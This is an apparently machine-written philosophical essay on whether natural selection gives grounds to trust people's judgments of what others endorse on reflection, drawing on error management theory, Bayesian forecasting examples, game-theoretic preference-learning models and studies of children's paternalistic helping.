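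Wilkins and Griffiths test whether a domain has a bridge by checking whether truth plays any part in the leading evolutionary explanations of its beliefs. It plays none in the explanations of religious beliefs, which appeal to the solidarity of believers or an overactive tendency to see agents behind events, and would work equally well if every such belief were false. They reach the same verdict on moral beliefs, if these are beliefs about objective moral facts. Beliefs about a neighbor's next action do very well on this test. Kyriacou, in *Evolutionary Debunking*, lists the understanding of other minds among the capacities that philosophers have defended on evolutionary grounds. But understanding other minds includes both predicting that Ana will go out tonight and judging that she would endorse going out, and the prediction may have a bridge that the judgment lacks.

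A link between success and truth may also establish less than its defenders want. As Boucher (2021) argues in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, a system can have the function of tracking the truth and still be highly unreliable. For example, birds sometimes mistake a harmless bird overhead for a hawk. Their alarm exists because it is right when there is a hawk, and it could serve this function even if most alarms were false. Boucher would rather accept commonsense beliefs on their own strength, as the philosopher G. E. Moore did, and then use evolution to explain why they fit the world so well. This approach seems fine for the belief that one has two hands, but it is less convincing for beliefs about what a friend would endorse, on which sensible people often disagree.

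Kyriacou also argues that the principle undermines itself. It is hard to see how believing in Milvian bridges could have helped anyone in the Pleistocene, so the principle has no support by its own standard. He adds that debunking arguments rely on norms, such as proportioning belief to evidence, that may have no Milvian bridge either. He considers these objections strong but not conclusive. They count against using the principle as a general test of reasonable belief, but it can still be used more narrowly. Anyone who offers natural selection as the reason to trust a kind of judgment needs to explain how the truth of those judgments affected selection.

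### When errors are cheap

*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) explains how selection can favor a way of judging that produces more errors. A missed fire does much more harm than a false alarm, so engineers deliberately make fire alarms too sensitive, which increases errors but reduces damage. Haselton and Buss expect similar biases in human judgment wherever one kind of error was consistently more harmful during our evolution.

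They mainly apply the idea to reading intentions. An ancestral man who wrongly believed that a woman was interested in him wasted some time, while one who wrongly believed that she wasn't lost a chance to have children. They therefore predict that men overestimate women's interest. They also predict that women underestimate how likely a man is to stay, because a woman who trusted the wrong man could end up raising a child alone.

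In their first study, of 217 undergraduates, women rated men as more inclined to avoid commitment than men did (an average of 4.52 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale). Men saw more sexual interest than women did in acts such as smiling at someone at a party (3.70 against 3.39), but they did so whether a woman or a man was smiling, which is not quite what the theory predicts. Neither comparison shows which group was right. Haselton and Buss acknowledge that there is no objective measure of intentions, and that people may distort their reports about themselves.

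Later research has weakened this example. Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2020) also found that men tended to overestimate a partner's interest and women to underestimate it. But the difference became negligible once the researchers accounted for the raters' attitudes to casual sex and their tendency to project their own level of interest onto the partner. According to the review *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, evolutionary, cognitive and sociocultural explanations of men's misreadings still compete.

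The point about costs doesn't depend on this case, and it need not involve biased beliefs. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, let $z$ be the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the milder one. Someone who wants to keep expected costs down should guard against the worse error whenever the probability of the situation in which it can occur exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+z}$$

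Their example is George Clooney in a bar. If a missed opportunity is 99 times as bad for him as a slap in the face, he should approach any woman who is more than 1 percent likely to welcome him. If he knows that 2 percent of women would welcome him, he will approach every woman and get slapped 98 percent of the time, even though he has no false beliefs.

McKay and Efferson then show that infinitely many combinations of beliefs would raise his rate of approach equally. He might overrate his charm, exaggerate what he stands to lose by not approaching, or overestimate the chance that he is somewhere a slap hardly matters. He could even underrate his charm if one of the other beliefs made up for it. If selection favored the bold behavior, it could have done so through any of these combinations, so a biologist who knows which behavior selection favored still knows rather little about the beliefs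 behind it.

Error management theory concerns cases where one kind of error does more harm than another. If mistakes in either direction about the values other people endorse did the observer almost no harm, selection would not favor accurate judgments or any particular bias. People's beliefs about those values could then depend on other habits, such as projecting their own values onto others.

### The argument in five steps

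These ideas make it possible to state the objection to the appeal to evolution precisely.

1. Selection acts on attributions only through what the attributor does.
2. What the attributor does as a result pays off mainly through predicting others' acts.
3. Observers who predict alike fare alike.
4. Attributions of endorsed values can differ while predictions agree.
5. So selection gives little or no ground for trusting attributions of endorsed values.

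Premise 1 is hard to deny if "does" includes speaking, helping and taking sides, because a thought that never affected what a person did could not have affected how many children they raised. Premise 2 is a claim about what our ancestors gained from judging one another, and reasoning about examples will not settle it.

Premise 3 has to allow for the fact that two people who make the same forecasts may want different things. Suppose Ana's father and her landlord agree about how often she will gamble, but her father cares whether she would endorse her gambling, while the landlord cares only about the rent. They will treat her differently and may fare differently. But if the father's descendants do better because Ana saves, her saving helps them whether or not she endorses it. Selection might even favor fathers who sincerely believe that their daughters "really" want to save, regardless of whether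 that is true. The premise should therefore compare observers who have the same aims and agree about how Ana would respond to anything they might do.

The most general form of Premise 4 follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any behavior is compatible with any reward. A more ordinary example, from the discussion below *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, concerns a person who drinks coffee and does not take heroin. An AI might conclude that the person doesn't really want the coffee and drinks it because of some limitation. It might equally conclude that the person really wants heroin, since people who try it behave as though they want more, and is making a mistake by not trying it. With suitable assumptions about human irrationality, both conclusions predict the same behavior.

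But premise 4 says only that attributions *can* differ while predictions agree. How much the conclusion amounts to depends on how often they do.

### Ana's evenings

Ana gambles on 80 percent of evenings. According to hypothesis $H_1$, she gambles because she wants to, and she has no objection to it when she thinks it over. According to $H_2$, she endorses saving her money but lacks self-control. Assume that on both hypotheses the chance that she gambles is 0.8 each evening, whatever she did before. If she gambles on $k$ of $m$ evenings, then

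$$P(\text{record} \mid H_1) = P(\text{record} \mid H_2) = 0.8^k \times 0.2^{m-k}$$

Two neighbors, Ben and Clara, watch Ana. Ben starts with a probability of 0.9 on $H_1$, the hypothesis that she is content, and Clara starts with 0.1. Since the likelihoods are equal, no record of Ana's evenings can change either probability. Every day both forecast an 80 percent chance that she will gamble, and both are perfectly calibrated. After fifty years of this, they would still disagree just as strongly about whether she is content.

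Then a friend offers to lock up Ana's money for a month. Suppose that she would accept with probability 0.1 if $H_1$ is true and 0.7 if $H_2$ is true. Now the neighbors' forecasts differ:

$$\text{Ben: } 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.16$$

$$\text{Clara: } 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.64$$

A log score measures how good such forecasts are. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened, so it is zero for someone who was certain and right, and it falls steeply for someone who was confident and wrong. A forecaster's expected score is highest when the stated probability is the true one. If $H_2$ is true, Ana accepts with probability 0.7, and the expected scores are

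$$\text{Ben: } 0.7 \ln 0.16 + 0.3 \ln 0.84 \approx -1.34$$

$$\text{Clara: } 0.7 \ln 0.64 + 0.3 \ln 0.36 \approx -0.62$$

Clara comes close to the best possible expected score, which is about −0.61. If $H_1$ is true, Ben does better.

| | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $H_2$ before the offer | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Forecast that Ana gambles tonight | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Forecast that she accepts the offer | 0.16 | 0.64 |
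| Expected log score on the offer if $H_2$ is true | −1.34 | −0.62 |
| Expected log score on the offer if $H_1$ is true | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Probability of $H_2$ if she accepts | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Probability of $H_2$ if she refuses | 0.04 | 0.75 |

If Ana accepts, the odds in favor of $H_2$ rise by a factor of $0.7/0.1 = 7$ for both neighbors. Ben's odds go from $1:9$ to $7:9$, a larger change than fifty years of watching the evenings could produce, though he still leans slightly toward $H_1$. A second acceptance, if it were independent of the first, would raise his probability for $H_2$ to about 84 percent.

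### How strong the pressure would be

A better forecast helps Clara only if it changes what she does. Suppose the neighbors have to decide whether to make the offer themselves. Making it takes 4 units of effort, and an acceptance brings in 10, because Ana can then repay a loan. Ben expects 1.6 back, so he doesn't make the offer, while Clara expects 6.4 and does. On average, she gains $0.7 \times 10 - 4 = 3$ if $H_2$ is true and loses 3 if $H_1$ is true.

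Let $q$ be the share of people like Ana for whom $H_2$ is true, $n$ the number of such occasions in a lifetime, and $s$ a factor that scales the stakes up or down. Clara's average lifetime advantage over Ben is

$$\Delta = ns\,[3q - 3(1-q)] = 3ns(2q-1)$$

If most such gamblers would rather save, selection favors people who start with Clara's prior, and if most are content, it favors those who start with Ben's. So even here, selection favors assumptions that fit the people an observer is likely to meet, rather than insight into Ana in particular.

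The advantage grows in proportion to how often these occasions arise and how much is at stake. It disappears when both neighbors would do the same thing, as they would if the offer cost 1 unit (both would make it) or 7 (neither would). It also disappears when $n$ is zero, as it is for values that never show in conduct, such as the idealized values of Nora with her undetected heart defect. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* contains a general model with a similar structure. In it, investment in telling two states of the world apart depends on the sum of the costs of the two errors, each weighted by the frequency of the state in which it can occur, and the returns diminish as the costs grow.

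Suppose Ben and Clara forecast 900 ordinary evenings for every offer. If $H_2$ is true, Ben's poor forecast of the offer lowers his average log score by about 0.0008. A third neighbor who understood Ana's values as well as Clara does, but thought Ana gambled on 78 percent of evenings, would lose about 0.0012. If every forecast mattered equally, being slightly wrong about Ana's habits would be worse than being almost entirely wrong about her values. A single offer with very high stakes could reverse this.

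The best evolutionary reply is that people judge Ana with the same mental machinery they use for everyone else, including a cousin who drinks, a neighbor with a temper and a child who has promised not to touch the honey. Across all the people an observer deals with, occasions when endorsed values make a difference may be fairly common. A compact model that includes people's actual aims and weaknesses may also handle new situations better than a long list of habits. A skeptic might say that this seems right only for conduct, since an observer could remember that Ana accepts help against temptation without having any view about what she stands by. Still, the reply does change the "no ground" of step 5 to "some ground", and how much depends on how often such occasions arose and how much they mattered.

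### Borrowing trust from a better-tested faculty

Natural selection could not have tested many of the beliefs people hold. Being right about quantum superpositions, for example, did not help our ancestors have more children. Wilkins and Griffiths admit that there is no direct Milvian bridge to such beliefs and propose an indirect one. Selection gives us reason to trust our everyday faculties, which we can use to check the data and arguments that scientists offer for their conclusions and methods. We can also use these faculties to find their own faults, as people do when they measure the lines in a visual illusion.

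Trust in people's predictions might extend to their judgments about endorsed values in the same way. If selection made people good at predicting conduct, they can look for conduct that depends on what a person endorses. Clara can offer to lock up Ana's money, ask her about gambling once on a quiet morning and again a month later, and see whether she looks for help when nobody is watching. Each hypothesis implies something about the results, and Clara can check those implications with an ability she has reason to trust.

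This argument supports Clara's methods well, but it gives much less support to the immediate impression, formed over the garden fence, that Ana is unhappy with her life. Most attributions of values are immediate impressions like this one. Trusting careful methods does not change them, just as trusting careful measurement does not make the lines in an illusion look their true length.

Another difficulty is that the numbers 0.1 and 0.7, which Clara needs to interpret the offer, rest on an assumption about how endorsing something affects what people do. Ana might enjoy gambling, see nothing wrong with it, and hand over her money because she hates disappointing a friend. Clara can test this by having a stranger or a machine make the offer, but each new test needs an assumption of the same kind. Testing helps as long as the hypotheses predict different results. If two hypotheses about Ana predict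 the same result for every test, being able to predict what she does won't show which is right, and Clara must again rely on the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Correction within a lifetime

Selection need not be the only source of accurate value attributions, because people also learn from being corrected. A child who misjudges what her brother cares about finds out when he shouts at her, and people who are wrong about their friends are corrected by them over decades. In Kahane's terms, this reply challenges the causal premise. Even if an untuned prior explains why Ben first thought that Ana was content, it may not explain why he still thinks so after living next to her for fifty years. He may have acquired good reasons, or he may have acquired rationalizations, for instance by attributing every sign of regret to a bad night at the gambling tables.

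Conversation provides many more chances to discover a mistaken attribution than locked boxes do. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, a paper on why people credit others with understanding them, describes how this limits the damage, because one person can state an inference and the other can correct it. For example, Ben can say, "You do love your evenings out", and Ana can tell him that she'd rather have the money.

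Suppose Ana would say so with probability 0.8 if $H_2$ is true and 0.4 if $H_1$ is true, since many contented gamblers also say what respectable neighbors like to hear. Her remark then doubles the odds, and Ben's probability for $H_2$ rises from 10 percent to about 18. Five such remarks would raise it to 78 percent if they were independent, but they aren't, because if Ana was being polite on Monday, she is probably being polite on Friday too. Being corrected in this way trains Ben to describe Ana in words she will accept. That makes him better at judging her avowed values, but it helps him judge her endorsed values only to the extent that she is candid and has thought about the matter.

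*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives some grounds for optimism about learning. In its model, people receive private signals about which of two states the world is in, update their beliefs, and then choose one after another, while later people watch the earlier choices. Some people misread the signals because of an inherited bias. Unless the bias is strong, their beliefs still tend to move toward the truth, but only if the signals depend on the state of the world. Ana's ordinary evenings are equally likely under both hypotheses, so even an unbiased learner couldn't use them to tell which is true.

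Learning from other people can also go wrong. In both the model and an accompanying experiment, some populations settled on a widespread error because people copied common choices. This happened only when the possible errors were equally harmful and no cognitive bias favored one choice. Opinions about which values a stranger endorses may often meet similar conditions, because a mistake in either direction does little harm to the person who holds the opinion.

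Experience can mislead even people who learn from it carefully. A counselor at an addiction clinic meets gamblers who have asked for help, most of whom would rather save, while a bartender at the casino meets gamblers who are enjoying themselves. Both may be well calibrated about the people they see. If the counselor's nephew and the bartender's daughter move in next door to Ana, each will start with a prior that their relative learned from real cases, and they may disagree about her for as long as Ben and Clara did.

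## Whether knowing what others endorse ever paid in evolution

The case against the appeal to evolution assumed that judging other people's minds benefited our ancestors mainly by helping them predict what others would do. To test that assumption, we need to ask what they could have gained from knowing one another's wants and values. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, the economists Robalino and Robson (2014) model one such gain in detail. In their model, players who learn what others prefer displace players who don't. This supports the appeal to evolution for preferences that show in choices. Because the model's assumptions are explicit, we can also check what happens when players have values that don't show in their choices.

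### Learning what others prefer

In the simplest version, one player moves and then the other does. Suppose Ida and Jon gather food together. Ida decides whether they go to the river or the wood, and Jon decides what they collect. By the river he can choose fish, which are worth 9 to Ida, or reeds, worth 1. In the wood he can choose honey, worth 7 to her, or mushrooms, worth 5. Ida knows what each outcome is worth to her but not what it is worth to Jon. If she compares averages, she picks the wood (6 against 5). But if Jon prefers fish to reeds, she should pick the river, which would bring her 9. If he is equally likely to prefer either, any rule based only on Ida's own payoffs gives the wrong choice half the time in games like this one.

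The full model allows more than two moves, and a large population fills each role. In each round, randomly matched players play a game with a fixed tree, whose endpoints are randomly assigned outcomes from a common stock. Everyone can see the earlier games and what people chose in them. When the stock holds $|Z|$ outcomes, about $|Z|^\alpha$ rounds pass before a new one is added, so new outcomes arrive more often when $\alpha$ is low.

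Naive players can be as clever as one likes in familiar games, but in each unfamiliar game they start afresh and react only to their own payoffs. Preference learners notice which of two outcomes other players choose and apply this to games they have never seen. The most successful of them reason backward, working out what the last player will do, then what the player before will do given that, and so on. When everyone plays this way, the result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each choice is the best one given what will follow.

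After each round, strategies that earned more become more common. Robalino and Robson's main theorem says that if players have $A$ actions at each decision and

$$1 < \alpha < A^2 - 1,$$

the preference learners who reason backward eventually take over every role except the last mover's, where all strategies already choose alike.

The proof is long, but simple counting explains why $\alpha$ has to lie between 1 and 3 when each decision has two actions. With $\alpha = 2$ and a stock of 100 outcomes, the four endpoints can be filled in $100^4$, or 100 million, ways. At most a million rounds have gone by, so a naive player in Ida's position has met at most 1 percent of the possible games. But the newest outcome has created only 99 new pairs for Jon to choose between, and Ida has 10,000 rounds in which to see such choices. As the stock grows, the games become almost entirely unfamiliar while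 Jon's ranking becomes almost entirely known. If $\alpha$ is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast even for the preference learners. If it is above 3, a naive Ida has already seen nearly every game and may do just as well. Between these limits, preference learners win even if their extra reasoning slightly reduces their fitness.

Robalino and Robson's model formalizes the idea that a compact model of a person's aims handles new situations better than a list of habits. Earlier models of strategic reasoning tended to find that simple players who happened to use the right strategy could compete with smarter ones. In Robalino and Robson's model, simple players eventually fall behind because no naive rule fits every future game.

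### A second ordering

Ida learns how Jon ranks outcomes by watching his choices. Two assumptions make this ranking easy to infer. First, players always take a dominant action when they have one, meaning an action whose every possible outcome is better for them than any outcome of the alternatives. The last mover therefore always takes what he prefers. Second, each role has so many players that nobody gains by misleading the others. If Jon were the only one in his role, he might take the reeds today so that Ida would give up on the river and take him to the wood, where the honey is. In a large population with random matching, one odd choice doesn't affect what players in Ida's role believe, so he may as well take the fish. Robalino and Robson argue that the first assumption could be derived from the second, since strategies that pass up dominant actions would dwindle.

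These assumptions leave no room for weakness of will. In terms of planner and reward, they fix the planner in advance as someone who takes the outcome he ranks higher. The model also equates each outcome with its payoffs, and those payoffs determine which strategies spread. Jon therefore chooses what he wants, and what he wants is what is good for his reproduction.

Now give Jon a second ordering. He takes honey over mushrooms whenever he can, but on reflection he would stand by leaving the honey for the children. Let $\succ$ be the ordering that governs his choices and $\triangleright$ the one he endorses, and suppose that $\triangleright$ never affects what he does or says. Ida's payoff in a game $g$ is then

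$$\pi_{\text{Ida}}\big(g,\; c(H,g),\; b_{\succ}(g)\big)$$

where $c(H,g)$ is the choice she makes after the history $H$, and $b_{\succ}(g)$ is how Jon responds. The history contains only games and choices. The endorsed ordering $\triangleright$ appears nowhere in the formula, so no payoff depends on it.

An Ida who thinks Jon is at peace with taking the honey and one who thinks he is ashamed of it will do equally well, like Ben and Clara on Ana's ordinary evenings. The model defines a strategy as a rule that leads from histories and games to actions, so both Idas have the same strategy. Robalino and Robson remark that their sophisticated players could be "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that behave like people but have no inner life. If forming an opinion about Jon's shame took any effort, an Ida who didn't form one would do slightly better, and selection would slowly eliminate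 such opinions, whether or not they were true.

All this assumes that $\triangleright$ never shows in Jon's behavior. Suppose instead that he leaves the honey alone in the morning and gives in at night, when he is tired. Ida can then gain by learning both patterns, and Robalino and Robson expect that their learners could be extended to cope with occasional shifts in preference. But she needs to know only what he takes in the morning and at night. Knowing which of the two choices he endorses helps her further only when a situation comes up that neither pattern covers, such as a stranger offering to teach him to store honey out of reach.

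### Real players, and players who deceive

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying “Theory of Mind”*, tested whether people learn preferences in this way. They recruited 174 students, made half of them first movers like Ida, and had everyone play 90 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Each game used four of seven possible outcomes, which allowed 105 strategically distinct games. First movers saw their own earnings at each endpoint and a question mark in place of their partner's. Each amount a first mover could earn was always paired with the same amount for the partner, so first movers could work out how partners ranked the outcomes by watching them choose.

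The researchers gradually made the games harder. After round 15 they dropped games in which the first mover had a dominant action, and after round 30 they also dropped those she could solve by picking the side with the higher average payoff. First movers chose correctly 92 percent of the time when they had a dominant action and 84 percent when the correct side had the higher average. In the last 60 rounds they were right 69 percent of the time when the averages were tied and 48 percent when the wrong side had the higher average. Their choices improved over those rounds. They were also more likely to be right in an unfamiliar game if earlier choices had revealed the answer, which naive learning cannot explain.

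The effect was moderate. First movers relied heavily on what their own partners had done and neglected the other pairs' choices, although these were also on the screen. Those who reported fewer autism-spectrum traits on a questionnaire learned better, which suggests that the skill is part of theory of mind in the psychological sense.

In theory, a preference learner's advantage over a naive player grows quickly with the number of outcomes. When that number doubles, a naive player needs sixteen times as many examples, while a preference learner needs four times as many. A preference learner who also assumes that preferences are transitive (if Jon takes fish over honey and honey over reeds, he would take fish over reeds) needs only twice as many.

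But the researchers had created the preferences with payments. Second movers took the larger of two sums about 90 percent of the time, and their explanations afterward suggested that the exceptions were often due to misunderstanding the game. Nobody had to judge whether a partner would stand by a choice on reflection. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn a preference ordering that shows in choices, which is all the model requires of them.

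Early humans did not live in huge, randomly matched populations, so they often had reasons to mislead one another. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how the ability to deceive evolves together with what players want. Each player has preferences, which may differ from what benefits reproduction, and a level of cognitive sophistication, with higher levels carrying a larger fitness penalty. When players of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the opponent's preferences perfectly and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do next. If no deception occurs, both players see each other's preferences.

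One might expect deception to ruin cooperation, but Heller and Mohlin show that in almost all games only efficient outcomes, which maximize the players' total payoff, can be stable. If players also have a way to punish one another, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when

$$\text{gain from cheating} < \min_n \frac{k_n}{q_n}$$

where $k_n$ is the cost of reaching level $n$ and $q_n$ is the probability that someone at that level deceives someone at the lowest. Suppose that two hunters get 5 each if they cooperate, a lone cheat gets 7 and leaves the victim 1, and mutual cheating gives each 2. The gain from cheating is 2. If the only useful step up in sophistication costs 1.5 and deceives naive hunters half the time, the ratio is 3 and cooperation is stable. If it deceives them 90 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.7 and cooperation is not.

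These preferences can be noble in a way that Jon's are not. A hunter may like cooperating even when cheating would benefit him more. But others still need to know his preferences because they determine what he does next, which is what a deceiver lies about. In such a contest, selection makes people better both at detecting what others are about to do and at hiding what they themselves are about to do. Heller and Mohlin quote the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who warn that signs of feeling, such as tightened lips, also evolved and that others can mimic them. So a long history of reading faces doesn't guarantee that people read them accurately, even when judging the wants that guide action.

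### Partners who will face temptation

Endorsed values are more likely to matter when someone must choose a partner now based on how that partner will act under temptation months later. People do consider later conduct when they choose partners. The review *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* reports that participants in experiments strongly prefer partners who cooperated before, which is sensible because a person's behavior in one cooperative game predicts their behavior in others fairly well. People also trust charity donors more and choose them more often, and in many cases the donors are more cooperative.

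Now suppose that a tempted person acts on what he endorses with probability $s$, and that otherwise something else decides, in which case he keeps faith with probability $t$. Then

$$P(\text{keeps faith} \mid \text{endorses it}) = s + (1-s)\,t$$

$$P(\text{keeps faith} \mid \text{does not}) = (1-s)\,t$$

The probability that a partner keeps faith is higher by $s$ if the partner endorses loyalty. With $s = 0.7$ and $t = 0.2$, a partner who endorses loyalty keeps faith 76 percent of the time and one who doesn't 6 percent, so a chooser has good reason to consider what partners endorse. With $s = 0.1$ and the same $t$, the figures are 28 and 18 percent, and a chooser would do better to find out who else will be watching.

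Psychologists have measured quantities close to $s$, but for avowed values and stated intentions. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared how people rated ten kinds of values with how often they acted on them, as reported by themselves, their partners or their peers. The link was strong for tradition and love of excitement, but only marginal for conformity, security, achievement and benevolence, the value one would most like to find in a partner. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social pressure explains the difference, because it leads even people who place little value on kindness to be kind most of the time. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then tracked their behavior. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behavior by 0.36. An ancestor who knew what a companion sincerely meant to do therefore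 probably knew something useful, but far from everything, about what the companion would do.

Self-control matters as much as values here. *Moral disciplining* (2023) uses it to explain why many societies condemn drinking, gluttony and even dancing, which seem to harm nobody. It argues that cooperation takes restraint, so people come to treat indulgence as a sign of an unreliable partner. A reply, *On Cooperative Libertines and Wicked Puritans*, points out that restraint can also serve bad ends, and that willingness to follow the goals of one's group and friends is a better sign of a cooperative character. The formula supports the reply, because a high $s$ makes a partner safer only if he endorses keeping faith. If he has decided to rob you, self-control makes him more dangerous.

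A good judge of partners would benefit from estimating both what people endorse and how firmly they act on it. But the gain depends on how those people then behave. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* shows this with a model in which people first decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Patient people are more likely to contribute and, later, to honor that trust, so contributing is a useful sign. The benefit that the project creates does not appear in any of the conditions for equilibrium, and the results would hold equally for a display of loyalty that helped no one. The choosers need a partner who will honor their trust later, even when that means giving something up. A patient person who would abandon their loyalty if they thought about it honestly is therefore as good a partner as any other, provided they never do think about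 it that way.

The same is true of someone who stays honest because he is afraid of his father-in-law. He behaves exactly like a person who endorses honesty until his father-in-law dies. Knowing why a partner behaves well helps when circumstances change, for the same reason that knowing Jon's ranking helps in a new game. This seems the most promising explanation of how selection could have improved judgments of what others endorse. But nobody has measured how often new temptations in ancestral groups revealed who was loyal and who had behaved well only because they were watched.

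### Promises and threats

Someone who makes a promise asks the listener to rely on what they will do later. *Cooperating to show that you care* explains that such a signal of intent can be honest only if sending it is worthwhile for those who mean it but not for those who don't. Similarly, picking fights is worthwhile only for good fighters, who are less likely to get hurt. A suitor who spends a summer building a house for his bride's family sends such a signal, because the work would not be worthwhile for a man who plans to leave in autumn.

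One theory, named after the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, is that emotions make promises believable. Sympathy and gratitude move people to be generous even when it doesn't benefit them, and they show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake, so cooperators can find one another. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* is evidence against this, at least among strangers. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a game show in which contestants could lie in the early stages and then chose whether to share or steal the prize. Contestants cooperated less with someone who had lied, but only if the lie was of a certain type. They evidently did look for signs of what the others would do in the final round.

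People who sincerely endorse a promise tend to keep it, but they may carry out a threat that they would entirely reject on reflection. Suppose a hot-tempered neighbor swears to burn your barn if your goat gets into his field again, though the idea would appall him if he reflected on it. If you recognize this and conclude that the threat is empty, you may lose the barn, because his temper makes him act before he reflects. Someone who knew nothing about his considered values but took his temper seriously would fence in the goat. Selection for dealing well with threats therefore favors attention to the wants that guide action, and insight into endorsed values can do harm if given too much weight.

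### Persuading, bargaining, teaching and regret

Persuasion comes closer to testing knowledge of what people endorse than the cases discussed so far, because the other person actually thinks the matter over. Suppose Ida wants Jon's family to join hers for the winter. Flattery and beer may be enough to get Jon to agree tonight, but if she needs his family to stay until spring, she has to find reasons that will still convince him after he has slept on it and talked to his wife. Over a lifetime, people who could tell which reasons would last would have kept more allies. Selection would therefore reward accurately predicting what people would conclude after reflection, on the questions they argued about. It would equally reward skill at changing what people value, which is part of mindshaping (making people's minds and conduct fit shared norms) and doesn't require knowing what they valued before.

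A bargainer mostly needs to know the worst terms the other side will accept. A trader may believe on reflection that she ought to be generous and still haggle hard, so a customer who counts on her generosity loses. Considered values matter more in bargains that take months to carry out, because a partner who comes to think the terms unjust may work badly or walk away. Even then, the customer needs to foresee the bad work, whether it comes from a considered judgment of injustice or from envy. Bargaining also gives both sides a reason to misstate what they care about, so it is a poor setting for learning what people endorse from what they say.

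In teaching, the pupil is perhaps the one who gains most from telling endorsed conduct from lapses. A boy who learns toolmaking from his aunt should copy the slow way she prepares the stone, not the shortcut she takes when she is tired. If she would disown the shortcut, that is a useful sign that it makes bad axes. But his success depends on the axes, so if she sincerely endorses a useless ritual of spitting on the stone, learning it gains him nothing except perhaps her approval, which has some value. Selection would favor attention to a teacher's considered views to the extent that those views are a guide to what works.

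People also gain by foreseeing others' regret. If Ida talks Jon into a marriage he comes to regret, he may blame her for years. Early humans could seldom be sure they would never meet again, so such blame could do real harm. *Predictable and predictive emotions* quotes the saying "you always meet twice in a lifetime" to explain why selection may have favored cooperation even when an encounter looked like the only one. But regret is a reaction to how things turned out. Jon may regret a reasonable choice because his wife fell ill, and blame Ida for it, even though he would endorse the choice given what he knew at the time. He may also be happy with a foolish choice that ended well. To predict blame accurately, a person would sometimes have to misjudge what others endorse, or at least set it aside.

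### Helping people against their wishes

Relatives have an unusual stake in one another's lives. In the standard account of kin selection, a gene for helping can spread when

$$r\,b > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ the benefit to the relative and $r$ their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Biologists count both cost and benefit in offspring. Someone who stops a sister from eating unripe berries she craves raises $b$ whether or not she would thank him for it. So this is a case where knowing more than the other person's next move can pay, and the five-step argument has to make room for it.

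Selection, however, favors knowing what will keep the relative alive and fertile. Suppose that the sister, after careful thought, wants to remain unmarried and serve at a shrine. Selection would favor brothers who pushed her to marry, if pushing worked, and, like Ana's father, they might do best with a convenient belief about what she wants. Her considered view affects their success mainly by leading her to resist. Help takes less effort to give if she will come to accept it than if she fights it, so the brothers benefit from predicting her conduct, such as whether she would run away on the eve of the wedding.

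Even young children will go against a person's request in order to help them. *When kids know better* (Alia Martin and Kristina Olson, 2013) reports three studies of this, with 58 three-year-olds in total (Nicholson, *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*). An experimenter asked for an object for a particular purpose, such as a cup to pour water into, and sometimes pointed to one that wouldn't work because it had a hole in the bottom. In the first study, nineteen children handed over the requested object in 97.4 percent of trials when it worked, but in only 31.6 percent when it was broken (BPS Research Digest, 2013). When they didn't hand over the broken object, they usually offered the working one, often with an explanation.

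To check whether children simply prefer working objects, Martin and Olson had the experimenter ask for things to throw in the trash, and the children gave her whatever she asked for. In the third study, she sometimes wanted the broken cup for a job it could do, such as cutting a circle out of play dough, and they gave it to her. They also warned her, unprompted, when she was about to use an object that would not serve her purpose. Children also expect this sort of help from others. In *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, 502 children between three and twelve heard about a character who unknowingly asks for a broken cup. They predicted that another character would hand over an unbroken one, though they were less likely to predict this if the two characters were enemies.

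These three-year-olds go beyond the experimenter's request and work out what she would ask for if she knew about the hole. People take the same step with Yudkowsky's Fred and his diamond. The ability is impressive, but it is a modest kind of idealization, because the experimenter has said what she wants to do and lacks only one fact, which she will discover as soon as she pours the water. A child who has guessed wrong will find out within seconds.

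A later study tested what children do when someone asks for something that would harm them. Martin, Lin and Olson (2016), in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, told five-year-olds that they could send a snack to a child in another room, whom they saw on a screen. The other child was an actor in a recording, Benjamin for boys and Simone for girls. Benjamin asked for chocolate. For half of the 40 children in the first experiment, his mother then came in and reminded him that chocolate always made him very sick, and he agreed. For the others, she mentioned only that he had been sick the week before. Fifteen of 20 children sent chocolate when it was harmless, and five of 20 did when it would make him sick. The rest sent fruit snacks. Nearly all the children remembered what he had asked for.

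When the alternative was carrots, children no longer overrode his request for chocolate, although it would still make him sick. They would send carrots if he asked for them, so they were not simply acting on their own tastes. They seem to have weighed what he wanted against what would happen to him, and looked for a substitute he might still enjoy.

This does not settle whether the children acted on what Benjamin would endorse. He knew about the sickness and never said he wanted to avoid it. Martin and colleagues stress this difference from the cup, and they explain that the children cared about how he would fare. Of the 15 who overrode him in the first experiment, only four mentioned the sickness when asked why. The children may have thought that he would be grateful later, or only that being sick is bad. Separating these explanations would require one recipient who has considered the sickness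 and still wants the chocolate, and another who regrets having asked for it.

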